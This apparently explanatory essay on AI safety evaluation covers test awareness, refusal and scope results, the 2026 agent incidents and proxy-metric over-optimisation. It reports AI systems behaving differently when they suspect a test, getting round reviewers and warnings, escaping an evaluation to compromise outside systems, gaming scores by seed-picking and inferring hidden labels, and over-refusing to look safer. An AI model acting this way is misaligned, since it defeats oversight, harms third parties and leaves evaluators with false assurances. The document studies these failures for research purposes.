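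Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that it knew it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model's representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when it read a series of emails meant to provoke it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed these representations by steering. Hua, who was working on a similar project, explains that the researchers used SAE latents related to evaluations, along with directions from contrasting pairs of sentences, one calling a scenario fictional and the other real.

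With the representations suppressed, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. The unsteered model's misbehaviour rates in those cases were therefore probably too low as estimates of what it would do if it took the scenario to be real. Steering can disturb a model in other ways too, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. (It is also a practical use for SAE latents, though the sentence pairs needed no SAE.)

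Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness of being tested was not the main reason for the model's better results. The model also improved on parts of the evaluation that looked just like situations it could meet in ordinary use, which it could not have distinguished from real ones. This sensible check suggests that a scorer should give more weight to improvements on tests that nobody could tell apart from real work.

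Such tests are becoming harder to design. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real usage. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from three scenarios involving blackmail, murder and a false accusation of financial crime. The model had recognised them as tests so often that Anthropic no longer trusted the results to represent real behaviour.

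Awareness of being tested also makes the correlations described above harder to interpret. If more capable models are better at recognising tests and behave better when they do, safety scores will rise with capability even if conduct in use stays the same.

### Refusals and authorised scope in one system card

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers both refusals and scope (whether an agent does only what its user has authorised).

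OpenAI measured refusals with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and scope by putting models in situations where ignoring a restriction would help them finish a task. In one test, an automated reviewer had just blocked the model's action as unsafe. In another, the model met a barrier such as an access warning. In a third, the model faced extremely hard hacking exercises with an easier target nearby that it was not supposed to attack.

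The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate test of scope, also in simulation. It gave models a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and counted how often they carried out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on). The rates in the last row of this table come from Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, and the others come from OpenAI's card.

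| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cybersecurity jailbreaks | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Refused severe biological jailbreaks | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Tried to get round the automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

In the first five rows, Astra looks much safer than the earlier model. The refusal figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to get past its previous models. But in the last row the earlier model looks safer, even though that row measures the same property as the three above it.

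Part of the reversal may be due to capability. Astra is better at hacking, so it can complete attacks that a weaker model would attempt and fail. The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. In the results in OpenAI's card, Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access and it had to infer the limit, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% and the 29.2% probably come from different versions of the test.

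Evaluation awareness could have raised the rate in this test instead of lowering it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had concluded that the environment was simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act in real use. The institute is running further experiments on this. It also notes that, in real incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions.

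Two smaller models in the same family give a clearer example of refusal rates failing to predict how well a model stays within scope. GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3% of the severe biological jailbreaks, up from its predecessor's 10.3%, but it ignored warnings only modestly less often than that predecessor. GPT-6 Luna refused fewer of the jailbreaks, 73.0%, but its failures on the warnings test dropped much more compared with the model it replaced.

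### A simulation of ordinary work

OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary use. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model continue from the same point, and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol 73, a difference too large to be chance. These tasks are also much closer to real work than a test with a planted target.

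However, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, and the same card reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's (invented figures). The true totals would then be about 91 and 85, and most of the improvement would disappear. The real difference in detection is probably smaller, because OpenAI found that a monitor can usually recognise highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning.

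Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the filter would miss any awareness that a model didn't write down.

In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

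### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes them as still trying to complete their assignment. The agents used unauthorised means, but their task was legitimate, so a model with a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests could have done the same.

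Two months later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within scope and on telling users accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits, so a developer that rewarded only task completion could easily make a model worse at staying within scope.

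The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra rested on internal tests, and it partly counts in favour of testing because OpenAI detected the problem before the public had access. The incidents, by contrast, were unplanned. In one, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

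In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its newest models as low instead of very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

This evidence is not enough to calculate how well refusal rates predict conduct. There are only a few incidents, and the number of comparable tasks that ended without one is unknown. The best-documented cases occurred during training or evaluation, often without the safeguards applied to customers' requests. Most of the details come from the developers themselves, so a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. After July, OpenAI also changed its training, isolation and monitoring at around the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. A useful comparison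 would need several developers to report incidents per million agent tasks, using the same definition of an incident, for models whose refusal rates are already public.

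## What happens when AI agents optimise an alignment score

AI agents may make hundreds or thousands of attempts to raise an agenda's metric, so a scorer needs to know whether the metric still works under that much selection. Researchers can test this by optimising the metric while recording a second, better measure that they don't use in the optimisation.

### Measured curves of over-optimisation

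Gao and colleagues ran the classic version of this test in 2022. They treated one fixed reward model as the truth, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised a language model against the proxies. They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. These curves fitted the reference score:

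best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the reference score over the original model. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from the original ones, and equals the square root of the KL divergence between the distributions of answers before and after optimisation. α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data.

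The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising past both peaks.

For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so the distance d grows slowly with the number of samples n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the reference score peaks at about 150 samples and is still at 81% of its peak at 10,000 samples.

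One obvious remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the reference score. Their reference was itself a model standing in for human labels, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this limits any inference to deployed systems. The shape of their reinforcement learning curve has some support from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which found that it also fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

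*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimising an imperfect proxy can make the true score rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. The paper also describes an automated change to a prompt that raised a score for the quality of a model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

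*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured a case where the true reward never rose. The proxy rewarded surface features of a legal-reasoning model's answers, and training increased those features until the answers reached the length limit. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Anyone who waited for the true reward to fall before distrusting the proxy would have missed this failure.

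### Nine agents and a single score

The nine agents of Wen and colleagues, which reached 0.97 where two researchers had reached 0.23, were optimising a quantity called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80% (invented figures), PGR is 0.75. Both models were small Qwen models, and the task was to predict which chat response people prefer. The human baseline is easy to beat because the researchers only tuned four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for a combined 800 hours.

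The agents sent their predictions to a server that returned a score, as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into validation data, so the 0.97 probably includes some luck. Across their three tasks, the agents also exploited the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- They tried many random seeds, kept the best result and built on it.
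- They worked out some of the hidden labels from changes in the score.
- On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which also bypassed the teacher.

Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

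On mathematics and coding, methods that used patterns in the dataset as shortcuts also scored well on data from a different source, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on chat data, which was harder to exploit. They then tried two of the resulting methods on the other tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse.

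Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, so the trial is little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. They suspect they extracted the model's preferences badly. One failed trial is weak evidence that such methods can't work at scale, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

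### Ten failures with several benchmarks each

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made the score harder to exploit by combining three to five benchmarks for each problem. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

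The agents optimised the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. A method that closes none of the gap on at least one benchmark scores zero.

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, training models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. These are the scores of the winning methods:

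| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
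| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The agents never saw the test questions, and each failure also had a second benchmark that they didn't know about. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so their best independent check is Petri, an audit in which a language model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and rates its worst behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, and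 the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the optimised benchmarks.

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues had three teams of agents each optimise a single jailbreak benchmark, the median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. But each team's winner had an average change within 0.03 of zero on the benchmarks its team had not optimised. A similar test on prompt injection was less clear. The winner closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark and almost none on two others, but it also closed 69.4% on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues do not address that last result when they conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark.

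The agents also found that refusing more was an easy way to look safer. In a separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues used Petri to score ten kinds of harm together. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but it failed a check for over-refusal, as did every other submission that scored above 21.6. The best accepted submission scored 21.6 and was right at the check's limit for over-refusal.

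In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This run also optimised the Petri score, so Petri could not serve as an independent check.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose training methods. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

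Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. If all 150 were equally good, the top one would still score about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement noise above its true value. Retraining the winner with new seeds and scoring it again would remove this bias, but the agents would still have the advantage of having learned from earlier attempts. The result is good evidence that agents can search through many ideas at low cost, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people do.

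### Whether automated research hides its errors better

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but false assurances of safety, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Their main concern is tasks that have no clear criterion of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future system. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to work on failures where a benchmark decides what works. But people still had to choose the benchmarks and set the limits, and those choices need the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues also give five reasons why errors may be harder to spot in automated research than in human research, and the two experiments bear on each to some extent.

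When agents are trained to win human approval, the errors that remain should mostly be ones reviewers miss. The experiments suggest that automated checks have the same problem. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but with their sample sizes, the check could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, but a drop in all ten models is unlikely to be chance. Some of the loss may be a normal effect of fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much selection added to it. Either way, the claim that these methods preserve general capability is too strong.

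**Alien mistakes.** Agents may make errors that no human would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for. Wen and colleagues predicted none of the exploits, which supports this. However, they easily understood the exploits once they saw them, and keeping the best of many random seeds is a fault human researchers know well.

Agents with the same weights and training data may share the same errors. Their methods were similar. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In a test on jailbreaks, starting five agents from five different human ideas increased variety only for about the first 20 methods. The checks were related too, because Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the agents' code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in Petri.

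Suppose three checks each have a 10% chance of missing a problem. If they are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, but if they share the same blind spot, all three will miss it one time in ten. Neither experiment shows that Claude models have such a blind spot. Repeating the audit with human judges or another developer's model would be a good way to look for one.

**Research volume.** Anyone who combines a large body of results into an overall judgement of safety may miss links between the studies. Neither experiment tried this, so this reason remains untested. But there was already too much research for people to check everything. Chen and colleagues used language models to check 1,601 attempts for cheating, and the models flagged 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had simply rerun the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported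 method, though the monitor may have missed other cases. The rate could also be much higher on harder problems. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that cannot be done honestly.

Future solutions may depend on concepts that humans can't follow, which would leave people unable to evaluate the arguments for them. There is no sign of this yet. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But the agents worked on small training problems, and the concern is about systems much more capable than people.

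The experiments therefore most strongly support the worries about optimisation pressure and correlation. They also show that researchers who expect agents to exploit the score can catch many errors, though this is easier when the task has a right answer to check against.

### What would show that a metric had survived

A metric still works under optimisation if the methods it ranks highest are also the best on a reference measure that nobody has optimised or used for selection, and if this stays true as the number of attempts grows. Showing that the top-ranked method beats an untrained model is not enough, because a mediocre method might beat it by the same margin.

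Chen and colleagues ran a small test of the right kind. For two failures, they took methods from different points in the ranking and audited each one 100 times with Petri, where lower scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
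| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement in the audit result came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. Above the middle, the optimised score kept rising but the audit result hardly changed, with no clear fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured. The metric was therefore good for rejecting poor methods, but this test doesn't show that it could pick the best of the good ones.

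Chen and colleagues offer three explanations: there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may be as safe as they can get, or the improvement may continue too slowly for the test to detect. Prompt injection scores had little room to improve, since the best possible score is 1. That can't explain the result for deception, where the winner still scored 5.7. Given the error margins, the deception winner could be anywhere from about 0.7 points safer than the middle method to 1.1 points less safe. Narrowing that margin to half a point either way would take about 300 audits per method instead of 100.

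A larger version of this test would give a convincing result if it retrained many methods from the upper half of the ranking, each with new seeds, and used a reference measure that doesn't depend on the same family of models. If the reference score kept improving up to the top-ranked method, a scorer could trust the metric for about as many attempts as the agents had made.

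## How to discount a proxy metric when rating an agenda

Few alignment metrics have passed a test like that, so a scorer usually has to decide how much credit to give a metric whose validity is uncertain. Researchers disagree about how much alignment research should rely on such metrics.

### Whether alignment research should aim at a score

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks argues that alignment auditing, which investigates AI systems for concerning goals or behaviour, needs a shared measure of progress. He proposes that researchers plant a problem in a model, let an AI agent look for it, and count how often the agent succeeds with and without a new tool. If a tool for comparing two models helped agents find more of the planted problems, its builder would know that it works. Without such a measure, Marks says, nobody can tell which approaches are working,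 and a few prominent researchers end up deciding what everyone else works on.

He admits that the measure isn't ready. Researchers had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and he estimates that building it took 8 to 12 months of full-time work. Methods that find planted problems might miss problems that arise naturally.

One commenter replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead researchers. He thought confusion and disagreement are normal in a young science, and that junior researchers should learn to judge research for themselves instead of optimising someone else's proxy. Marks agreed about bad metrics, but thought his own could be a good one. Another commenter would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if the audit found planted problems every time, because a capable system might exploit the auditors' blind spots. A third expected most auditing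 methods to succeed either almost always or almost never on a given test model. If so, a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% would matter much less than a tool that solves a case where everything else fails.

Marks and his critic agree that a bad metric can be worse than none. If so, scorers shouldn't automatically give an agenda credit for having a metric. Baker's model of distorted incentives supports them in one case. When the easiest way to raise a score also does harm, any reward for the score makes things worse.

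Carlsmith thinks that research can be fairly easy to evaluate without a clear numerical metric. He attributes the good record of sciences like biology and physics to experiments that test ideas and to mathematics that others can check. Much alignment research is also experimental, and researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model and run tests at computer speed. He worries more about conceptual work, such as threat models and overall arguments that a system is safe.

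If he is right, a scorer who discounts an agenda's headline number shouldn't conclude that nobody can judge the agenda's results. Researchers discovered through ordinary experiments, for example, that reconstruction error was a poor guide to whether SAEs had found a model's concepts.

### Proxy tasks and feedback that is unsafe to obtain

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes a middle position. The interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and now thinks it would have progressed faster if it had not measured its work by sparsity and reconstruction. The researchers could lower the reconstruction error, but while it remained above zero, they couldn't say what the improvement meant for anyone using the SAE. They now want each project to have a "North Star" (a goal that matters for safety) and a proxy task (an objective test on today's models). A proxy task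 is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as performance. In one such task, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

Google DeepMind warns that people can over-optimise proxy tasks. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a benchmark full of them but miss real strategic deception. It therefore advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies and to change any that stop tracking the goal.

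Critics ask how anyone would notice that this had happened. The advice doesn't specify how often to check, who should do it, or what result should end a task's use. The clue was obvious in the team's main example because Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate fell to an implausibly low 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised the rate to about 8%. If the rate had instead fallen gradually from 8% to 5% over several models, people might well have called it progress.

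Another criticism is that research on a model's internals takes more effort than simpler methods but has to beat them on the same task, so work that improves understanding without improving the score will lose support. This worry is fair if the target property is understanding, but much weaker if the target is a practical ability, such as detecting harmful requests.

A more basic limit is that some feedback is unsafe to obtain. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. A company training an AI to trade can test it with pretend money and then with real money, which gives more direct feedback but is riskier. Even an irresponsible company could survive several failures and learn from them. The equivalent for alignment would be to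 deploy a misaligned superintelligence, and nobody would survive to learn from the failure.

How much a scorer can trust a proxy metric depends on whether the claim it supports can be tested safely. Anyone can safely test whether Zephyr-7B still knows some biology, for example. But no metric available today deserves a high validity rating for the claim that a far more capable model would stay within its limits when it had a real chance to take control, because there is no safe way to test that.

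### Naming the property and the decision

The procedure below is original to this reference. It turns the evidence on a metric into a credit between 0 and 1. Nobody has tested whether scorers who use it make better choices.

Discounting a proxy metric starts with stating the target property as a claim that evidence could contradict. "SAEs help people understand models" is too vague. Two specific claims are "an SAE's latents match the concepts the model uses" and "people detect harmful requests better with SAE latents than without them". A metric may be decent evidence for one of these claims and useless for the other.

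The scorer should also state which decision depends on the metric, because some decisions require a much more reliable metric than others. Rejecting the worst candidates requires the least. Choosing the best of several good candidates requires the metric to distinguish between them at the top of its range. Reconstruction fidelity, for example, is good enough for rejecting poor SAEs but not for choosing among decent ones. Claiming that a model meets an absolute standard requires the metric's absolute values to be meaningful. Giving the score to AI agents to optimise requires the most reliable metric.

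### Rating reliability and validity separately

Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in scores between candidates that comes from real differences in what the metric measures, as opposed to noise:

R = (spread between candidates)² / [(spread between candidates)² + (spread between repeats)²]

In Chanin's audit, reconstruction error varied 14.2 times as much between SAEs as it did at random, and automated interpretability varied 1.8 times as much. If these are ratios of standard deviations, the reliabilities are about 0.995 and 0.76. The audited SAEs had clearly different designs, so both metrics would be less reliable for SAEs that are nearly alike.

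Validity, V, is how closely the metric would track the target property if someone repeated the measurement until the noise averaged out. Keeping noise out of this rating matters. In the standard model of measurement error, a noisy metric's correlation with a perfectly measured target is

observed correlation = V × √R

A scorer who takes the observed correlation as the validity rating and then multiplies it by reliability has counted the noise twice.

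Alignment researchers can rarely calculate V, so most ratings will be judgements. These bands make it easier for two scorers to mean the same thing by a number:

| Validity | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Candidates without the target property score about as well as candidates with it |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | The metric identifies poor candidates but doesn't reliably rank decent ones |
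| 0.4 to 0.6 | It agrees with a better measure in at least two independent tests, with some known failures |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | The agreement also holds among top scorers and after people have tried to raise the score |
| 0.9 to 1 | The metric is practically the target property itself |

### Collecting evidence of validity

Tests with known answers are the best place to start where they exist. Examples are SAE tests that use artificial features and unlearning tests that use invented birthdays. Failing such a test is usually more informative than passing it.

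Random baselines show how much of a score comes from learning:

learned share = (trained score − random score) / (trained score − guessing score)

The trained SAE in Chanin's comparison with a random one scores 0.858 on sparse probing, and its learned share is about 32%. The learned share is a better starting point than the score for a claim that the SAE has learned a lot. It isn't a validity rating, because an SAE could learn something other than the target property, but it shows that a high score may mean little.

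The next kind of evidence is practical use. A method should be compared with a strong, simple alternative on more than one task, because a method's rank can depend heavily on the task, as it did in AxBench.

Recovery tests check whether the property survives an attempt to reverse it. Researchers developed them for unlearning, where retraining often brings the knowledge back, but jailbreaks test refusals in the same way. A model that refuses a plain request but grants it when it is reworded still has the tendency that safety training was meant to remove.

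The last kind of evidence is performance after optimisation, measured on a reference that nobody used to choose the winner. Few metrics have such evidence, and a scorer should not give a metric more than about 0.6 without it, unless the metric is so close to the target property that raising one without the other would be hard.

A scorer shouldn't average the results of these tests. If a metric passes four tests and badly fails the one most relevant to the decision, that failure should determine the rating. In Chanin's artificial data, for example, SCR with 10 latents removed ranked ordinary SAEs fairly well but misranked a perfect one. Someone using it to discard bad SAEs could reasonably give it 0.4 or 0.5 on that data, but someone trying to build the best possible SAE should give it close to zero.

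### Combining the ratings

The rule for combining the two ratings shouldn't let high reliability make up for low validity. Suppose metric A has a reliability of 0.9 and a validity of 0.2, so it gives almost the same result every time but mostly measures the wrong thing. Metric B has a reliability of 0.5 and a validity of 0.6, so it's noisy but measures roughly the right thing.

| Rule | Metric A (0.9 and 0.2) | Metric B (0.5 and 0.6) |
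|---|---|---|
| Average of the two ratings | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Product of the two ratings | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Cap, meaning the lower of the two | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The average treats the metrics as equals, which is wrong because only B can improve with repetition. If R is the reliability of one measurement, the average of k measurements has a reliability of

kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

Averaging four measurements of B raises its reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and its product from 0.30 to 0.48, but averaging even a thousand measurements of A can't raise its product above 0.20.

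The product and the cap both rank B higher, but they can produce different rankings. A metric C with a reliability of 0.9 and a validity of 0.4 has a product of 0.36, above B's 0.30, but a capped score of 0.4, below B's 0.5. The formula for an observed correlation, V × √R, gives 0.38 for C and 0.42 for B, so in this case the cap is more accurate and the plain product penalizes noise too heavily.

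A drawback of capping a metric's credit at the lower of its two ratings is that this ignores the higher one. A metric with a validity of 0.2 gets the same credit whether its reliability is 0.3 or 0.9, although the less reliable metric takes more work to use. A metric rated 0.6 on both gets 0.6 under the cap, but 0.36 if the ratings are multiplied. The cap suits rough ratings because it requires only that the two scales be comparable, while multiplying treats 0.4 as exactly twice as good as 0.2.

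The product seems the better default for rating evaluability, which includes how much work people need to do to judge a result, because noise adds to that work. If the two rules rank a pair of metrics differently, the scorer should repeat the noisier measurement before choosing between the rules. After four measurements, B ranks above C under both rules.

### Increasing the discount with the number of attempts

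A validity rating from a handful of ordinary candidates says little about the winner of a long search. Suppose a share d of the candidates is degenerate, meaning that they outscore every sound candidate without having the target property. The winner of n attempts is then sound with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, and the credit becomes

credit = R × V × (1 − d)ⁿ

With d at 1%, a validity of 0.6 is effectively 0.54 after 10 attempts and 0.22 after 100.

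Nobody knows d for a real metric, and measuring it by inspecting random candidates is slow. If someone inspects k candidates and finds none degenerate, d could still be as high as about 3/k (with 95% confidence). They would therefore need nearly 3,000 inspections to be confident that the winner of 100 attempts is at least 90% likely to be sound.

Inspecting the winner takes far less work. In the example with 100 attempts, the winner has a 37% chance of being sound. If it passes a check that catches 80% of degenerate candidates and never rejects a sound one, that chance rises to 74%, and the effective validity rises from 0.22 to about 0.45. This works only if nobody has also optimised against the check. A scorer should also count all the attempts behind a result, including unpublished ones. If the number is unknown, it is safer to assume 100 than one.

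Degenerate candidates aren't the only way for a long search to disappoint. The link between metric and target may simply weaken among high scorers, as it may have done in the comparison of 90 SAEs by Wang and colleagues. The earlier estimate, that the most interpretable SAE should steer about 1.1 standard deviations better than average, relied on converting Kendall's tau to an ordinary correlation. For two normally distributed scores, the conversion is

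r = sin(π × tau / 2)

which turns the reported tau of 0.298 into 0.45. The confidence interval for tau corresponds to gains of between 0.6 and 1.5.

This estimate assumes that an increase in interpretability is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Let P be the interpretability score and T the steering score, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that interpretability matters only in the lower half:

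T = 0.9 × min(P, 0) + 0.36 + noise

The correlation between P and T is still 0.45, so a scorer who saw only that figure couldn't tell the difference. But the top SAE would now be only 0.36 standard deviations better than average, the same as any other SAE in the upper half. The invented formula somewhat resembles Chen and colleagues' audit, where nearly all the improvement came below the middle of the ranking.

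Wang and colleagues claim that the correlation vanishes once researchers select each SAE's best latents for steering. If so, the expected gain is zero, because anyone who wanted to steer a model would select those latents. Their evidence doesn't establish this, but the estimate of 1.1 is still doubtful. It relies on a correlation of 0.45, which was measured without careful selection, and a scorer needs the correlation after selection, which is unknown. A scorer could reasonably assume a gain of anywhere from 0 to 1.1 and give automated interpretability a validity of 0.1 to 0.4 for this use.

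### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades and have much better data. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. Using one makes trials shorter and cheaper.

The best-known failure involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report that people with ventricular arrhythmia had almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. Three drugs suppressed the arrhythmia, and the US regulator approved them for severe cases. Eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them, although no trial had checked whether they reduced deaths.

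The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats, the surrogate, reduced deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. Among patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 on placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the group sizes as 755 and 743, so the death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%. The trial randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so a failure to improve the surrogate can't explain the result. A scorer who rated the drugs by the surrogate would have given the highest score to a treatment that more than doubled the death rate.

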